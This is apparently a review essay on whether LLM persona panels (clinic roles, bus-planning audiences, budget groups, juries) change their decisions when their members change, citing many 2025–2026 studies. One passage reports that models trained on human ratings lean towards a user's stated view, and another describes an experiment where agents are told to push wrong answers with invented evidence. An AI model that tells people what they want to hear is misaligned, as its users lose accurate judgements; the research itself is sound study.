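Industry associations and environmental groups probably disagree more than surgeons and GPs, who share training and read the same journals, so these figures are best treated as a cautious minimum for the effect of changing a panel's members. Even so, a simulated panel that regularly changed its choice when one member in ten was replaced would be more sensitive than we would expect from the evidence on human panels. One that gave the same ratings after every seat had passed from one interest to its opponent would be less sensitive than a panel of doctors.

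## Whether a role changes one simulated member's weights and choices

Replacing one panel member with another can change a decision only if the two would weigh the criteria differently or choose different options. The simplest way to check this for simulated members is to question each persona before showing it anyone else's position.

### Ratings from three clinic roles

*On the possibilities and limitations of LLM-based multi-agent systems* (Boresta, Giovannelli and colleagues, 2026) ran this check on appointment scheduling in an outpatient clinic. One model played an intake persona speaking for patients, a provider persona speaking for physicians, and a scheduler persona speaking for operations staff. Each persona rated the importance of three criteria from 1 to 9: patients' waiting time, the provider's idle time between patients, and the provider's overtime.

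The researchers wrote ten descriptions of a clinic session and made four versions of each. The ordinary version left the description unchanged. The second added 25 to 40 minutes to the average wait, and the third moved the clock two hours later and added 35 to 55 minutes of expected overtime. The fourth omitted the description. Each persona rated every version 20 times, for a total of 2,400 responses. The model was Qwen3.5-4B, which is small, with about four billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training).

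Boresta and colleagues averaged the repeated ratings after dropping outliers, then divided each average by the persona's total so that its weights sum to one. They measured role differentiation as

$$RD_r = w_{r,c(r)} - \frac{1}{2}\sum_{q \neq r} w_{q,c(r)}$$

where $w_{r,c}$ is again persona r's weight on criterion c, and c(r) is the criterion that belongs to its role: waiting for intake, overtime for the provider and idle time for the scheduler. If the provider gave overtime a weight of 0.45 and the other two gave it 0.35 and 0.37, the provider's score would be 0.09.

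| What the prompt showed | Intake, on waiting | Provider, on overtime | Scheduler, on idle time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary session | 0.087 | 0.094 | 0.078 |
| Long waits | 0.073 | 0.091 | 0.094 |
| Heavy overtime | 0.053 | 0.019 | 0.026 |
| No clinic description | 0.142 | 0.127 | 0.087 |

All 12 scores are positive, and their 95% intervals all lie above zero. The role prompts therefore changed the weights in the expected direction, at least before the personas discussed anything.

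The ratings also changed with the state of the clinic. When the prompt showed longer waits, the rating for waiting rose by 0.56 points for intake, 0.70 for the provider and 0.51 for the scheduler. When it showed more overtime, the rating for overtime rose by 2.87, 1.69 and 2.98 points, respectively. The provider's rating rose least, probably because it was already high. As a result, the three personas nearly agreed about overtime, and the provider's role differentiation fell to 0.019.

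A shared briefing can therefore reduce the differences between members. If a policy panel's briefing stresses that a climate target is about to be missed, every persona may give climate more weight, and replacing members would then have little effect.

The differences are also small. In the invented grid example, the NGO persona gave local acceptance 0.5 more weight than the industry persona did, so swapping one seat in ten moved the gap between the two plans by 0.15 through that criterion alone. A difference of 0.09 would move it by 0.027. Boresta and colleagues could detect differences of this size because they averaged 20 answers per persona and version. An organiser who asks each persona once will get noisier weights.

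The formula compares the personas only with one another. The study had no run without a role, so it can't show how far each persona differed from the model's default, or whether one of them matched it.

### Risk profiles for different stakeholders

Yadav, Gajcin and colleagues (2025) examined whether stakeholders differ in what they count as a risk in *Who Sees the Risk?* They had GPT-4o list the people who use or are affected by three AI systems, for medical diagnosis, self-driving vehicles and fraud detection. They then put each group into a short description of the system, such as surgeons using a diagnosis assistant, and reworded the description in six ways. An IBM tool built on a language model listed the risks for each wording.

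Yadav and colleagues counted a risk for a stakeholder only if it appeared in every rewording that produced any risks. They recorded a conflict whenever at least two stakeholders differed on a risk. They found conflicts over 20 of 30 risks for fraud detection, 14 of 25 for self-driving vehicles and 10 of 47 for medical diagnosis. Fraud analysts, patients, family members and transport regulators had relatively high shares of risks.

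These conflict rates are hard to interpret because random variation can count as conflict. Suppose the stakeholder made no difference and the model randomly flagged a certain risk in 90% of rewordings. With nine identical stakeholders and six rewordings each, the counting rule would still find a conflict over that risk more than 99% of the time. Running the same stakeholder several times and counting the conflicts would give a baseline, but the study reports none.

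### Choosing between two options

Because a persona can rate a criterion as important without giving anything up, Boresta and colleagues ran a second test to see what trade-offs personas would make. In it, patient, physician and operations personas chose between ways to run an emergency department.

The options came from an earlier simulation of a real planning problem about how many hours a week to open a minor injuries unit. Longer hours shorten the average wait but use more staff time. Each of the 11 options had a waiting time and a number of weekly opening hours, and none was better than another on both. The personas saw all 55 possible pairs in both orders, because language models often favour whichever option comes first.

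The researchers then fitted a model of the choices:

$$P(\text{shorter wait}) = \sigma(\theta_w\,\Delta w - \theta_c\,\Delta c + \gamma z)$$

Here Δw is how much shorter the wait is, and Δc is how many more opening hours it takes, both rescaled to comparable units. The last term accounts for presentation order, where z is 1 if the option with the shorter wait comes first and −1 if it comes second. A large positive γ therefore means a strong preference for whichever option comes first. The function σ turns the total into a probability. The implied weight on waiting is $\theta_w/(\theta_w+\theta_c)$.

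They fitted this model on 24 pairs and used it to predict new choices on the other 31. They also fitted a simpler model that used only the presentation order, for comparison. If a persona trades off waiting against opening hours, the fuller model should predict better.

| Model and persona | Implied weight on waiting (95% interval) | Same choice in both orders | Outcomes clearly improve prediction |
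|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, patient | 0.70 (0.00–1.00) | 26% | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B, physician | 1.00 (0.00–1.00) | 19% | No |
| Qwen3.5-9B, operations | 1.00 (0.55–1.00) | 23% | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B, patient | 0.75 (0.71–1.00) | 35% | Yes |
| Qwen3.5-27B, physician | 0.72 (0.67–1.00) | 29% | No |
| Qwen3.5-27B, operations | 0.64 (0.58–0.80) | 61% | Yes |

Adding the outcomes to presentation order improved prediction in only two of the six combinations. For the 9B model, both statistical models predicted "the first option" every time and were right in 85% to 90% of cases. When the personas saw a pair again in the same order, they repeated their choice 75% to 90% of the time, far more often than when the order was reversed, so chance variation doesn't explain the effect of order.

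In each of five extra pairs, one option was obviously better, with both a shorter wait and fewer opening hours. The 9B personas picked the worse option in 6 of 30 choices, always when it came first, and the 27B personas never picked it.

Even the two positive results show only that the outcomes influenced the choices, not that the role did. The patient persona put more weight on waiting than the operations persona, as one would expect, but the intervals for the two weights overlap.

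A strong bias towards the first option would also hide any effect of panel composition. If most members pick whichever pathway the prompt lists first, the panel will choose that pathway whoever is on it, and reordering the list will change the decision more than replacing an industry member with an NGO member.

### When stated weights and choices disagree

Economists distinguish stated preferences, which people report, from revealed preferences, which researchers infer from their choices. Gu, Wang and Han (2025) applied this distinction to language models in *Alignment Revisited*. They asked each model about a general principle, such as whether it is acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and then posed specific cases, such as a self-driving car that must either hit five pedestrians or swerve into someone else. The share of answers that followed a principle changed by an average of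 37 percentage points for GPT-4.1 and 36 for Gemini 2.0 Flash between the general question and the specific cases.

Some of those changes are reasonable. In one variant, swerving kills two people instead of one, and someone could reasonably accept one death but not two. Still, general statements were a poor guide to what these models would choose in specific cases.

How well a model's stated weights match its choices also depends on which answers the researcher allows. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) had 24 models compare 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, in the abstract and then resolve 3,000 dilemmas in which those values conflict. They ranked the values from each task and correlated the two rankings. When the models had to pick a side every time, the correlation for Llama 3.1 405B was about 0.2. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could also answer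 "equal" or "depends" in the abstract comparisons and the researchers dropped those answers. When neutral answers were allowed in the dilemmas too, many models declined to choose so often that their correlations fell to around zero or below.

A forced answer can therefore look like a preference where there is hardly one. The same could happen with criterion weights, because a persona that must put a number on every criterion will do so even where its prompt gives no guidance.

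Stated weights can also contradict one another. Some methods derive them by comparing two criteria at a time. If cost matters twice as much as fairness, and fairness twice as much as speed, then cost should matter about four times as much as speed. In an experiment reported in *CritLens* (2026), only 57.3% of a language model's comparison tables met the usual standard of consistency.

Mahajan and colleagues tried to fix the mismatch by putting each model's stated ranking into its instructions before it chose. A few models then chose more consistently with their ranking, but many became less consistent. Their paper cites Liu and colleagues (2025), who found that such prompting improved the match by about 23% with three values but only about 4% with six. Ross and Ross also give six examples of workshop criteria, so reminding their personas of the agreed weights might not help much.

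Boresta and colleagues' two tests can't measure this gap directly because they used different decisions and model sizes. They do show that clear role differences in ratings don't guarantee clear differences in choices.

This matters for Ross and Ross's workshop, which ranks the pathways by stated weights but then lets the panel choose. Suppose both personas in the grid example state their assigned weights but choose as if those weights had moved halfway to the model default. With six NGO seats out of ten, the stated weights would favour plan B but the panel would choose plan A, and an organiser would have to decide which counts as the panel's decision.

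### Personas compared with no persona

Comparing runs with and without a persona shows what the role adds to the model's default. Early studies gave reason to expect a modest effect. Yadav and colleagues cite Hu and Collier (2024), who found that adding demographic details to prompts brought modest but statistically significant improvements in simulations. *The Story Shapes the Agent* (Wang, Lester and Srivastava, 2026) reports that Gupta and colleagues (2023) found that models failed to keep to their personas when the prompt was reworded.

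Newer experiments find larger effects. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) wrote 24 personas with different priorities among their own earnings, a partner's earnings, equality and the environment, and ran a control without priorities. Three models of about 30 billion parameters played games in which these aims conflict, such as drawing on a shared resource that can run out. The researchers used the choices to estimate the weight placed on each aim, allowing for short-sighted planning and random slips.

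The control runs suggest that a model may not have a single default. In simple one-off tasks, such as dividing money, all three models gave their partner's earnings as much weight as their own and put a high weight on the environment. In the games, their choices almost entirely favoured their own earnings, and in the shared-resource game their weight on the environment was close to zero. The difference persisted in the last round, when there were no later rounds to plan for. An organiser who measures the default with a questionnaire may therefore misjudge where the personas will drift when they make choices.

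With personas, the estimated weights broadly followed the written priorities, with a correlation of 0.87 to 0.92 in the games and 0.83 in the one-off tasks. Personas with opposite priorities differed clearly. Of the weight they put on earnings, personas meant to ignore their partner's earnings gave those about 5%, and personas meant to care only about their partner's earnings gave them about 93%. Personas with closer priorities differed much less. Those meant to give earnings a third of their total weight gave 47% on average, and those meant to give half gave 48%.

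This suggests that replacing a panel member's persona with its opposite should have a detectable effect, but replacing it with a slightly more moderate one may have none.

The persona with only environmental priorities is the closest to an NGO seat. Its average weight on the environment was 0.88 and 0.99 in two of the games but only 0.42 in the shared-resource game. The lower weight could reflect a drift towards self-interest. It could also be a measurement problem, because restraint in that game can protect both the resource and the player's earnings, so the motives are hard to separate.

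Reusens, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?*, compared personas with a baseline in 240 choices between hotel rooms. The persona described the customer the model was booking for, so the model acted on behalf of a stakeholder rather than playing one. The researchers calculated how much extra the model would pay for each feature. For access to the hotel club, GPT-4o would pay about HK$1,350 a night without a persona, HK$160 when booking for a student on a tight budget, and HK$12,730 when booking for a business traveller.

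Both shifts go in the expected direction, but they are far too large. In the human study that Reusens and colleagues use as a reference, leisure travellers would pay HK$411 and business travellers HK$513, about a quarter more. In the simulation, the two differ by a factor of 80. This is partly because the measure divides by the weight on price, so it becomes very large when price hardly matters.

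Richer profiles may make simulated participants behave more like people. *Outraged AI* (2025) gave each simulated participant the age, gender and personality scores of one of 1,017 real people, then repeated the experiment without these profiles. The link between emotion and behaviour was closer to the human pattern with the profiles. Stakeholder personas rarely have such data, because each represents an organisation rather than a person who has filled in a questionnaire.

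### How much is instruction-following?

The hotel personas were so extreme partly because of their prompts. In the business prompt, the company was paying for everything, and in the student prompt, the student wanted a trip that was as cheap as possible. The model was following these prompts when it ignored price for the business traveler and considered little else for the student.

The same objection applies to Boresta and colleagues' ratings. Their provider prompt mentions "limiting work that extends beyond the scheduled end of the session", which is almost word for word the study's definition of overtime. The scheduler prompt mentions "reducing unused appointment gaps", which is idle time, and the intake prompt mentions timely access, which is waiting. The rating request also tells every persona to keep its stakeholder perspective and not to rate everything equally high. A positive role-differentiation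 score therefore shows that the model matched its assigned interest to the list of criteria, but it is little evidence of whether the model can identify what physicians want.

The emergency-department results fit this reading. The patient and the operations manager were the two 27B personas whose choices responded clearly to the outcomes, and each role has an obvious concern, waiting for the patient and staff time for the manager. A physician could reasonably care about either. Boresta and colleagues suggest this explanation but did not test it.

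Wang and colleagues removed the telling words from their personas, which were personality types rather than stakeholders. They built three games with the same structure but different stories: a disease outbreak, a computer fault and a jewel theft. In each, the model could read documents, talk to people, run tests or move around. Across 1,890 sessions, the story explained 5 to 31 times as much of the variation in reading, talking and testing as the persona did.

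The persona effects that carried over between stories came mostly from words that named an action, such as a preference for learning through conversation. When the researchers replaced those words in one persona with more abstract ones but kept its psychological content, its consistency across stories fell by 95%. This suggests that a general description such as "represents physicians" would produce much less stable weights than a prompt that mentions overtime. The 95% figure isn't the share of every persona effect that comes from following instructions, since personas still changed behaviour a good deal within a single story.

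Boresta and colleagues didn't run their roles without the phrases that match the criteria, so their study has no similar figure. Most of the difference between their roles could come from the model following instructions. This objection mostly doesn't apply to Yadav and colleagues' stakeholders, because their descriptions name a group without saying what it wants, but the differences between those stakeholders are hard to tell from noise.

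Naming an interest in a prompt is legitimate, because real delegates also arrive with instructions, such as a union representative's mandate to argue for wages. But the union writes that mandate, whereas the organiser writes the persona prompt. If the prompt largely fixes the weights, swapping personas mostly shows the consequences of what the organiser already believed about each group, and typing the weights into a spreadsheet would show the same thing with less effort. A language model is useful here only if it supplies something the prompt left out, such as how much a group's priorities should change when circumstances do. The overtime ratings are a modest example, because the personas were instructed to respond to the clinic's situation but not by how much.

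### Larger models

Boresta and colleagues used models of 4, 9 and 27 billion parameters, which are small by current standards. Some of the problems they found seem to come from the models' size. The 27B model passed the test in which one option was obviously better, which the 9B model failed, but it still picked the first option in 69% to 82% of the held-out choices.

Reusens and colleagues saw a similar pattern. They dropped four smaller models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, after finding that such models tended to pick the first room whatever it offered and sometimes seemed to prefer higher prices. Room features explained the choices of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4o much better, and explained those of Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model from early 2026, best of all. Gemini still leaned slightly towards the first option, but price and club access affected its choices far more.

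More capable models may also act more in line with what they state. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers to the abstract questions but not in the dilemmas, stated and revealed rankings tended to match more closely for more capable models, with a correlation of 0.58 across 16 models.

More capable models still have the instruction-following problem, and greater capability could make it worse. As the student traveller, Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the cheaper room every time, and GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B did so in more than 95% of cases. A real student might pay slightly more for a booking that can be cancelled. An industry persona that followed its prompt as strictly would reject any plan that raised costs, however small the increase and whatever the benefits.

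## Experiments that change who sits on the panel

Personas with different priorities can still settle on the same decision once they meet, so the most direct test is to run whole panels and change only their members. Cho and Wu did this for bus networks. They illustrate the problem with hearings on Boston's bus redesign in 2022, where attendees had a few minutes each and most asked the agency to keep their own route.

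### Eight audiences for one bus plan

Each simulated meeting has to settle on 12 bus routes. Cho and Wu used two standard test networks, one with 15 stops and one with 30. The map, the demand for travel between stops and the route-planning software stay the same in every run.

The audience comes from a fixed pool of 64 personas, all played by GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model. Each persona has an income, an age, a way of commuting, a home zone and weights on the planning criteria. The software draws eight members for each meeting, using a profile that makes some kinds of people more likely to attend. One profile is roughly representative, and the other seven favour particular groups, such as affluent seniors, car owners or residents who depend on buses. Each profile ran with ten random seeds, which set the random draws.

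Each run starts from a published plan that does well on the meeting's combined weights. A planning agent, also a language model, proposes a set of routes. The software calculates what the routes would cost passengers and the operator, how many trips need no transfer, and how many go unserved. Each member then writes a critique and gives the plan a vote between 0 and 1. The planning agent revises the routes in response, within a limit on edits, and the loop repeats for up to eight rounds.

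In half of these runs, a plan also had to pass three acceptance gates. The average vote had to reach 0.55, no more than 20% of trips could go unserved, and no group (by income, disability, commute or home zone) could fare very differently from the average. A run ended in the first round in which a plan passed all three. If none did, the software returned the plan that came closest. In a control without discussion, the starting plan was also the final plan.

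The table gives median results on the smaller network. Income skew measures how much the incomes at a meeting differ from those in the whole pool, on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Lower costs are better.

| Meeting profile | Income skew | Passenger cost, with gates | Passenger cost, no gates | Operator cost, with gates | Operator cost, no gates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Representative | 0.16 | 16.97 | 17.07 | 142 | 135 |
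| Civic regulars | 0.18 | 17.20 | 17.17 | 129 | 134 |
| Retired homeowners | 0.23 | 16.83 | 17.30 | 135 | 132 |
| Downtown professionals | 0.30 | 16.97 | 17.05 | 137 | 136 |
| Car owners | 0.37 | 17.01 | 17.09 | 135 | 131 |
| Equity voices | 0.38 | 16.82 | 17.38 | 139 | 132 |
| Affluent seniors | 0.41 | 16.71 | 17.83 | 136 | 122 |
| Transit-dependent residents | 0.45 | 16.76 | 17.90 | 134 | 131 |

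The meeting profile had no significant effect on any metric on either network. On the smaller network, every p-value was above 0.52, so differences at least this large would appear more than half the time even if attendance had no effect. Cho and Wu also report that the medians for passenger cost, operator cost and direct trips have a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) below 3%. The full range is wider. With gates, the highest median operator cost is 10% above the lowest.

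The order of the profiles is more informative than the size of the gaps. Affluent seniors and transit-dependent residents should want very different bus networks, yet their meetings produce the two lowest passenger costs with gates and the two highest without them. If the members' interests caused these differences, the two groups' results should be far apart, and removing the gates shouldn't reverse the effect.

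Cho and Wu see a pattern in the less typical results. Without gates, more skewed incomes went with larger gaps in passenger cost between groups of residents, but the rank correlation was only 0.11 (p = 0.35). On the smaller network, the 90th percentiles of passenger cost and of the gap between groups were also lowest for the representative meetings and highest for the most skewed ones. With ten runs per profile, each percentile depends on one or two runs, so this is weak support for their advice to use representative panels by default.

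The gates had a clearer effect. On the smaller network, at least 90% of runs passed, and the range of median passenger costs fell from 0.85 to 0.49. Runs of the same profile also varied less, with about a tenth of the ungated variance for most profiles. Early stopping may explain some of this, since a gated run ends as soon as a plan is good enough. On the larger network, only 20% to 50% of runs passed, mostly because too many trips went unserved, and the gates did not narrow the spread.

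### How much the bus experiment can tell us

Cho and Wu conclude that the design of the process matters more than who attends. Their data fit that conclusion, but they also fit a moderate effect of attendance that the experiment was too small to detect. With ten runs per profile, a simple comparison of two profiles would miss a difference of 0.9 standard deviations about half the time, and smaller differences more often. The correlation is weak, and with 80 runs its true value could plausibly lie between about −0.1 and 0.3. Cho and Wu themselves treat their p-values as a screening tool.

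Their claim about discussion is harder to accept. The control returned the same plan for every profile, and they infer that attendance affects the outcome through discussion. But on the smaller network the control picked from only 11 published plans, using the average weights of eight people. As the flip-point arithmetic shows, these averages can differ considerably without changing the winner. A longer list with more closely matched plans might have given different winners without any discussion.

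The comparison also favours their conclusion for a statistical reason. They measure spread as the highest result among the eight profiles minus the lowest. In the control this is zero, so adding discussion can only increase it. A language model's output varies from run to run, and each profile draws a different set of people, so some spread would appear even if the profiles had no effect. A fairer baseline would be the spread among eight meetings of the same profile.

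Turning on discussion changed the plans a great deal, but in the same direction for every audience. On the smaller network, operator cost fell from 312 to about 135, and the share of trips without a transfer fell from 99% to below 80%, even in meetings full of bus-dependent residents. The starting plan was very expensive to run, so a cheaper compromise may be sensible. But the shift was far larger than any difference between audiences, as one would expect if the planning agent or the personas shared a strong default.

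The personas are also residents, whereas a stakeholder panel consists mainly of organisations. A retired car owner may have mild views on bus transfers, but a union or an industry association represents narrow interests, so replacing one with its opponent should be a stronger test than changing the income mix of a group of residents.

### Panels that divide a budget

A much larger experiment found that membership had a clear effect. In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) asked groups of five AI agents to divide a budget among four priorities within an AI policy topic. On privacy, for example, the priorities included consent for the use of personal data and limits on government surveillance.

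Each agent represented one simulated person from a bank of 368. The agent interviewed its person and then argued for that person's views in the group. After each round, a separate model called the Policy Writer revised the draft budget. Before the discussion, each simulated person stated a preferred budget, which the researchers compared with the final budget.

Similarity here is the share of money that two budgets allocate in the same way. If a person wants a split of 40, 30, 20 and 10 and the group adopts 30, 30, 20 and 20, the similarity is 90 points. In 6,000 deliberations among agents built on Google's Gemini models, the final budget averaged 74.99 points of similarity to the one a participant wanted, compared with 68.77 for budgets from groups that did not represent that person. Being represented therefore brought the result 6.22 points closer, with a standard error of 0.09.

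A person's preferred budget was about 31.2 points away from the group's when they had no seat and about 25.0 points away when they had one, so a seat on the five-person panel closed about a fifth of the distance. If the Policy Writer had simply averaged the five members' preferred budgets, a seat would also have closed a fifth. Other processes could give the same figure, but it suggests that discussion doesn't necessarily remove the effect a seat would have under averaging.

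A member's influence also depended on how its agent argued. Anthis and colleagues estimate that raising an agent's target length from 5 to 100 words per message would bring the budget about 3.4 points closer to what the person it represented wanted. Moving from the most cooperative setting to the least would add about 3 points, stating the preferred percentages about 2.5, and speaking last instead of first nearly 2. An organiser who replaces a blunt, talkative industry persona with a brief, courteous NGO persona therefore changes both the interest represented and the style of argument, and some of the shift in the decision would come from the style.

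The researchers turned to budgets because their open-ended discussions produced too little disagreement. In 1,000 deliberations about rules for swarms of AI agents, every group agreed at the earliest point the format allowed, and 916 of the final policies required human approval for some kinds of action. Membership still affected the details. Personas found the rule they most wanted in their own group's policy 90% of the time, and in another group's policy 69% of the time.

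Part of that 21-point gap may come from the assignment, because some groups wrote rules for a specific setting, such as logistics or laboratory research, and others wrote general rules. Whatever the cause of the gap, the 69% means that most personas would have got their favourite rule without attending, so a reader who looked only at the main provisions would conclude that membership hardly matters.

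### Changing one stakeholder's aims

An organiser can keep the same list of stakeholders and change what one of them wants. Parashar, Li and colleagues (2026) tried this on a model power grid with 30 connection points, using *SEED-SET*, a method for finding test cases that matter to stakeholders. Each scenario specifies where to install small energy sources and how much reactive power (which helps keep voltages stable) each source can supply. The software scores the scenario on cost, uniform voltage, resilience and service to rural or neglected areas (which the paper calls priority).

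GPT-4o then compares two scenarios at a time and chooses the better one by a written criterion. A statistical model learns from these choices and proposes new scenarios that are likely to do well, so the search can move gradually through a very large set of options instead of picking from a short list.

In the test with several stakeholders, the criterion was a fair compromise among four listed groups. Policymakers and a community advocate wanted fairness and priority, and a market operator wanted low cost. The utility operator wanted resilience and low cost in one version, and only resilience in the other. Removing low cost from the utility operator's aims led the search to scenarios with much higher costs and better service to neglected areas.

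A calculation predicts the direction of this shift. If the four groups count equally and each divides its weight evenly among its aims, dropping that word lowers the average weight on cost from 0.375 to 0.25. The weight on resilience rises from 0.125 to 0.25, and the weight on priority stays the same. Service to neglected areas still improves because it is expensive and cost now counts for less.

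The test shows that a model can respond sensibly to one changed aim among seven, even when it has to balance four groups. But it involves no panel in the usual sense, because one prompt holds all four sets of aims and nobody discusses or votes. As with the clinic personas, the aims also name the quantities being measured, so Parashar and colleagues may have mainly tested instruction-following. A test of whether membership matters would replace the utility operator with a different group and leave the model to infer what that group wants.

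### How many members share a view

Averaging gives every panel member the same effect on the result, but a model that reads several opinions and then decides may not. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026) asked one agent to answer a question after reading the opinions of five others. They instructed between zero and five of those peers to argue for the same wrong answer. The table shows how often the deciding agent was right.

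| Deciding model and task | 0 wrong peers | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, ambiguous questions about gender | 97% | 98% | 96% | 83% | 38% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, social science exam questions | 75% | 75% | 74% | 66% | 55% | 42% |
| o4-mini, ambiguous questions about race | 99% | 99% | 99% | 67% | 55% | 28% |

In the ambiguous questions, the text doesn't contain the answer, so the right response is that nobody can tell. One or two wrong peers had almost no effect on GPT-4o and o4-mini, an OpenAI model that reasons before it answers. Their accuracy began to drop when the wrong peers became a majority. A test that swapped only two of the five seats would therefore have found the decision robust, even though swapping four would have shown that it wasn't.

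A policy choice has no correct answer, so a deciding model might give way sooner. The wrong peers were also unusually forceful, since their instructions allowed them to invent evidence. Argument length mattered here too. When a single wrong peer wrote three paragraphs instead of one sentence, the accuracy of Qwen2.5 14B, a mid-sized open model, fell from 81% to 72% on gender questions whose text contained the answer.

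Jones, Edwards and Hoffmann (2026), in *Drivers of LLM Consensus Formation Under Competing Incentives*, studied groups whose members want different things and have no facts to settle the disagreement. They placed 36 agents in a network, where each could see and message only its neighbours, and asked them all to agree on red or blue. Each agent earned £0.20 if everyone settled on its preferred colour, £0.15 if everyone settled on the other, and nothing otherwise.

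When preferences were split evenly, six open models reached agreement in none of 180 games. When 5 agents preferred red and 31 preferred blue, they agreed in 26 of 180, always on blue. The five were also the best-connected agents in the network, a position that has helped minorities win in experiments with people. These results show that a group's make-up can determine whether it agrees, but Jones and colleagues changed the minority's size and position together, so how much each contributed is unclear.

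Llama 3 8B was also biased towards red. When agents could message only their neighbours, the largest group among copies of the model was always red, even though half of the agents preferred blue in most of these games. A planner who saw only those results might think the red side had better arguments.

A panel's decision can also change when its members stay the same. In *Persona Inconstancy in Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration* (2024), GPT-3.5 personas of different nationalities discussed disputes in international relations. The spread of their private opinions before the discussion strongly influenced the group's decision. But even groups whose members all started with the same opinion sometimes ended with a new one.

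### Simulated juries

Juries are a natural place to study how a panel's membership affects its decisions because lawyers already try to influence who serves on them. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, Wu (2026) had 20 language models play jurors in 500 invented criminal cases. The jurors' politics ranged from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and a legal expert rated the severity of each possible verdict from 0 (not guilty) to 15. Conservative jurors were harsher than liberal ones across the models, which matches research on human jurors.

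Replacing a liberal juror with a conservative one should therefore raise a jury's average severity, but it may not change the verdict. American criminal juries normally have to be unanimous, so one holdout can block a conviction however severe the jury is on average. Wu did not simulate the jurors' discussion or vary the mix of jurors, so the experiment can't show how often a swap would produce a different verdict or no verdict.

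The same new juror could help one defendant and harm another, because in most of the models a defendant's statement worked better on jurors whose politics matched the defendant's background. Policy panels may behave in the same way. An industry persona might be lenient towards a factory but strict about a wildlife reserve, so a result from one decision may not carry over to another.

Choosing the members deliberately is an older idea in machine learning. Anthis and colleagues mention Jury Learning, a 2022 method from Gordon and colleagues that samples people by their relevance to the decision. The method makes the choice of members explicit, but somebody still has to decide who is relevant.

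### When a change of members changed the result

Changing the panel's members had the clearest effects where their aims matched the thing being decided. A person who wants 40% of a budget for privacy can ask for that, and a Policy Writer can move the draft a few points in response. In the bus meetings, a resident's circumstances had to shape a written critique, the critique had to change the planning agent's routes, and the routes had to change the average cost of travel. An audience could lose its influence at any of these steps, and comparing final plans can't show which one.

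The form of the answer also mattered, because a budget can shift slightly with each change of member, while a choice between fixed options stays the same until enough members favour a different one. In Ko and colleagues' experiments, the deciding agents were mostly not swayed until three of their five peers were wrong. For a panel of ten choosing among four pathways, both patterns suggest that replacing one member will usually change the weights slightly but not the chosen pathway.

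That remains a prediction, because none of these experiments replaced an industry association with an environmental group and reran the panel to see whether the energy pathway changed. The budget experiment has the closest method, with thousands of runs and a measurable effect for each seat, but its members were simulated citizens. The grid experiment is closer in subject, but it changed one stakeholder's stated aims and kept the same four stakeholders.

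## What discussion does to the differences between personas

Personas that disagree in private may soon stop disagreeing once they talk. In the bus meetings, discussion moved every audience's plan in the same direction, but in the budget groups, who held a seat still made a difference after the debate. Whether panel composition still has an effect after discussion depends more on the positions members reach than on how much they converge.

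Suppose the invented grid panel, with five industry and five NGO personas, talks until all ten hold the same weights. If they settle on the panel's own average, they give local acceptance a weight of 0.35 and choose plan B, just as they would have without talking. A panel with three NGO seats would settle on a different average and choose A, so the decision still depends on who is on the panel, even though each panel agrees completely. If everyone drifts to the model default instead, both panels choose A regardless of their make-up, which would be artificial consensus.

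### Why personas give way

One model usually plays every seat, so all the personas judge an argument by much the same standards. A point that persuades the industry persona is likely to persuade the NGO persona too. Wan, Wu and colleagues (*The Deliberative Illusion*, 2026) gave AI agents different facts and starting positions on 1,754 moral and news questions and let them discuss each one for three rounds. In 59% to 76% of cases, depending on the model and on who could hear whom, the group's final majority matched the answer the same model gives when asked directly. Guessing would match about half the time on a yes-or-no question, so the model's default answer influences the outcome but doesn't settle every case. Some matches may also arise because the facts favour that answer.

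Developers train language models partly on human ratings, and Boresta and colleagues cite evidence from Sharma and colleagues that models trained this way tend to lean towards whatever view a user has expressed. On a panel, the other members' statements could sway a model in the same way.

As a discussion goes on, the role prompt also makes up a smaller share of the text the model draws on to choose its next word. That text is mostly the role prompt at the start, but after twenty speeches it is mostly other speakers' arguments. In *Prompting Against Persona Drift*, Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) study persona drift, their term for the gradual move away from an assigned role. They cite Li and colleagues (2024), who found significant drift within eight rounds of conversation and suggested that the model's attention to its opening instructions decays.

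### Exchanging scores, exchanging arguments and averaging

Boresta and colleagues had the three clinic personas rate the criteria privately, then revise their ratings over three rounds. In one version, the personas saw only each other's scores. In another, each persona also gave a one-sentence reason and an objection to another persona's position. For comparison, the researchers used a formula, with no language model, that moved every score 35% of the way towards the group's average in each round.

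The private ratings had shown 12 role differences, one for each persona under each of four versions of the prompt. Few survived the talk:

| Stage | Role difference remains | Unclear | Role difference reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before discussion | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| After exchanging scores | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| After exchanging arguments | 1 | 8 | 3 |
| After averaging by formula | 12 | 0 | 0 |

The formula had to keep all 12, because moving everyone the same fraction of the way to the average leaves their order unchanged.

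The three differences that survived the exchange of scores all belonged to the scheduler. The strangest result is that other differences reversed. After the exchange, the provider persona gave overtime less weight than the other two personas did in all four versions, although its role is to limit overtime. Ordinary compromise can't explain this, because meeting halfway would leave the personas with equal scores. They may have passed one another because all three revised at the same moment, each moving towards the others' old scores. Boresta and colleagues did not test this explanation.

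Weakening influence of the role prompt can't be the main cause either, because Boresta and colleagues repeated the role description in every round and told the personas not to move "merely to create consensus". It is more likely that the personas adapted to the other scores or that the model has a tendency they all share. The researchers did not ask any persona to revise its scores alone, so some of the change may come from asking again with a different prompt. They also used a very small model.

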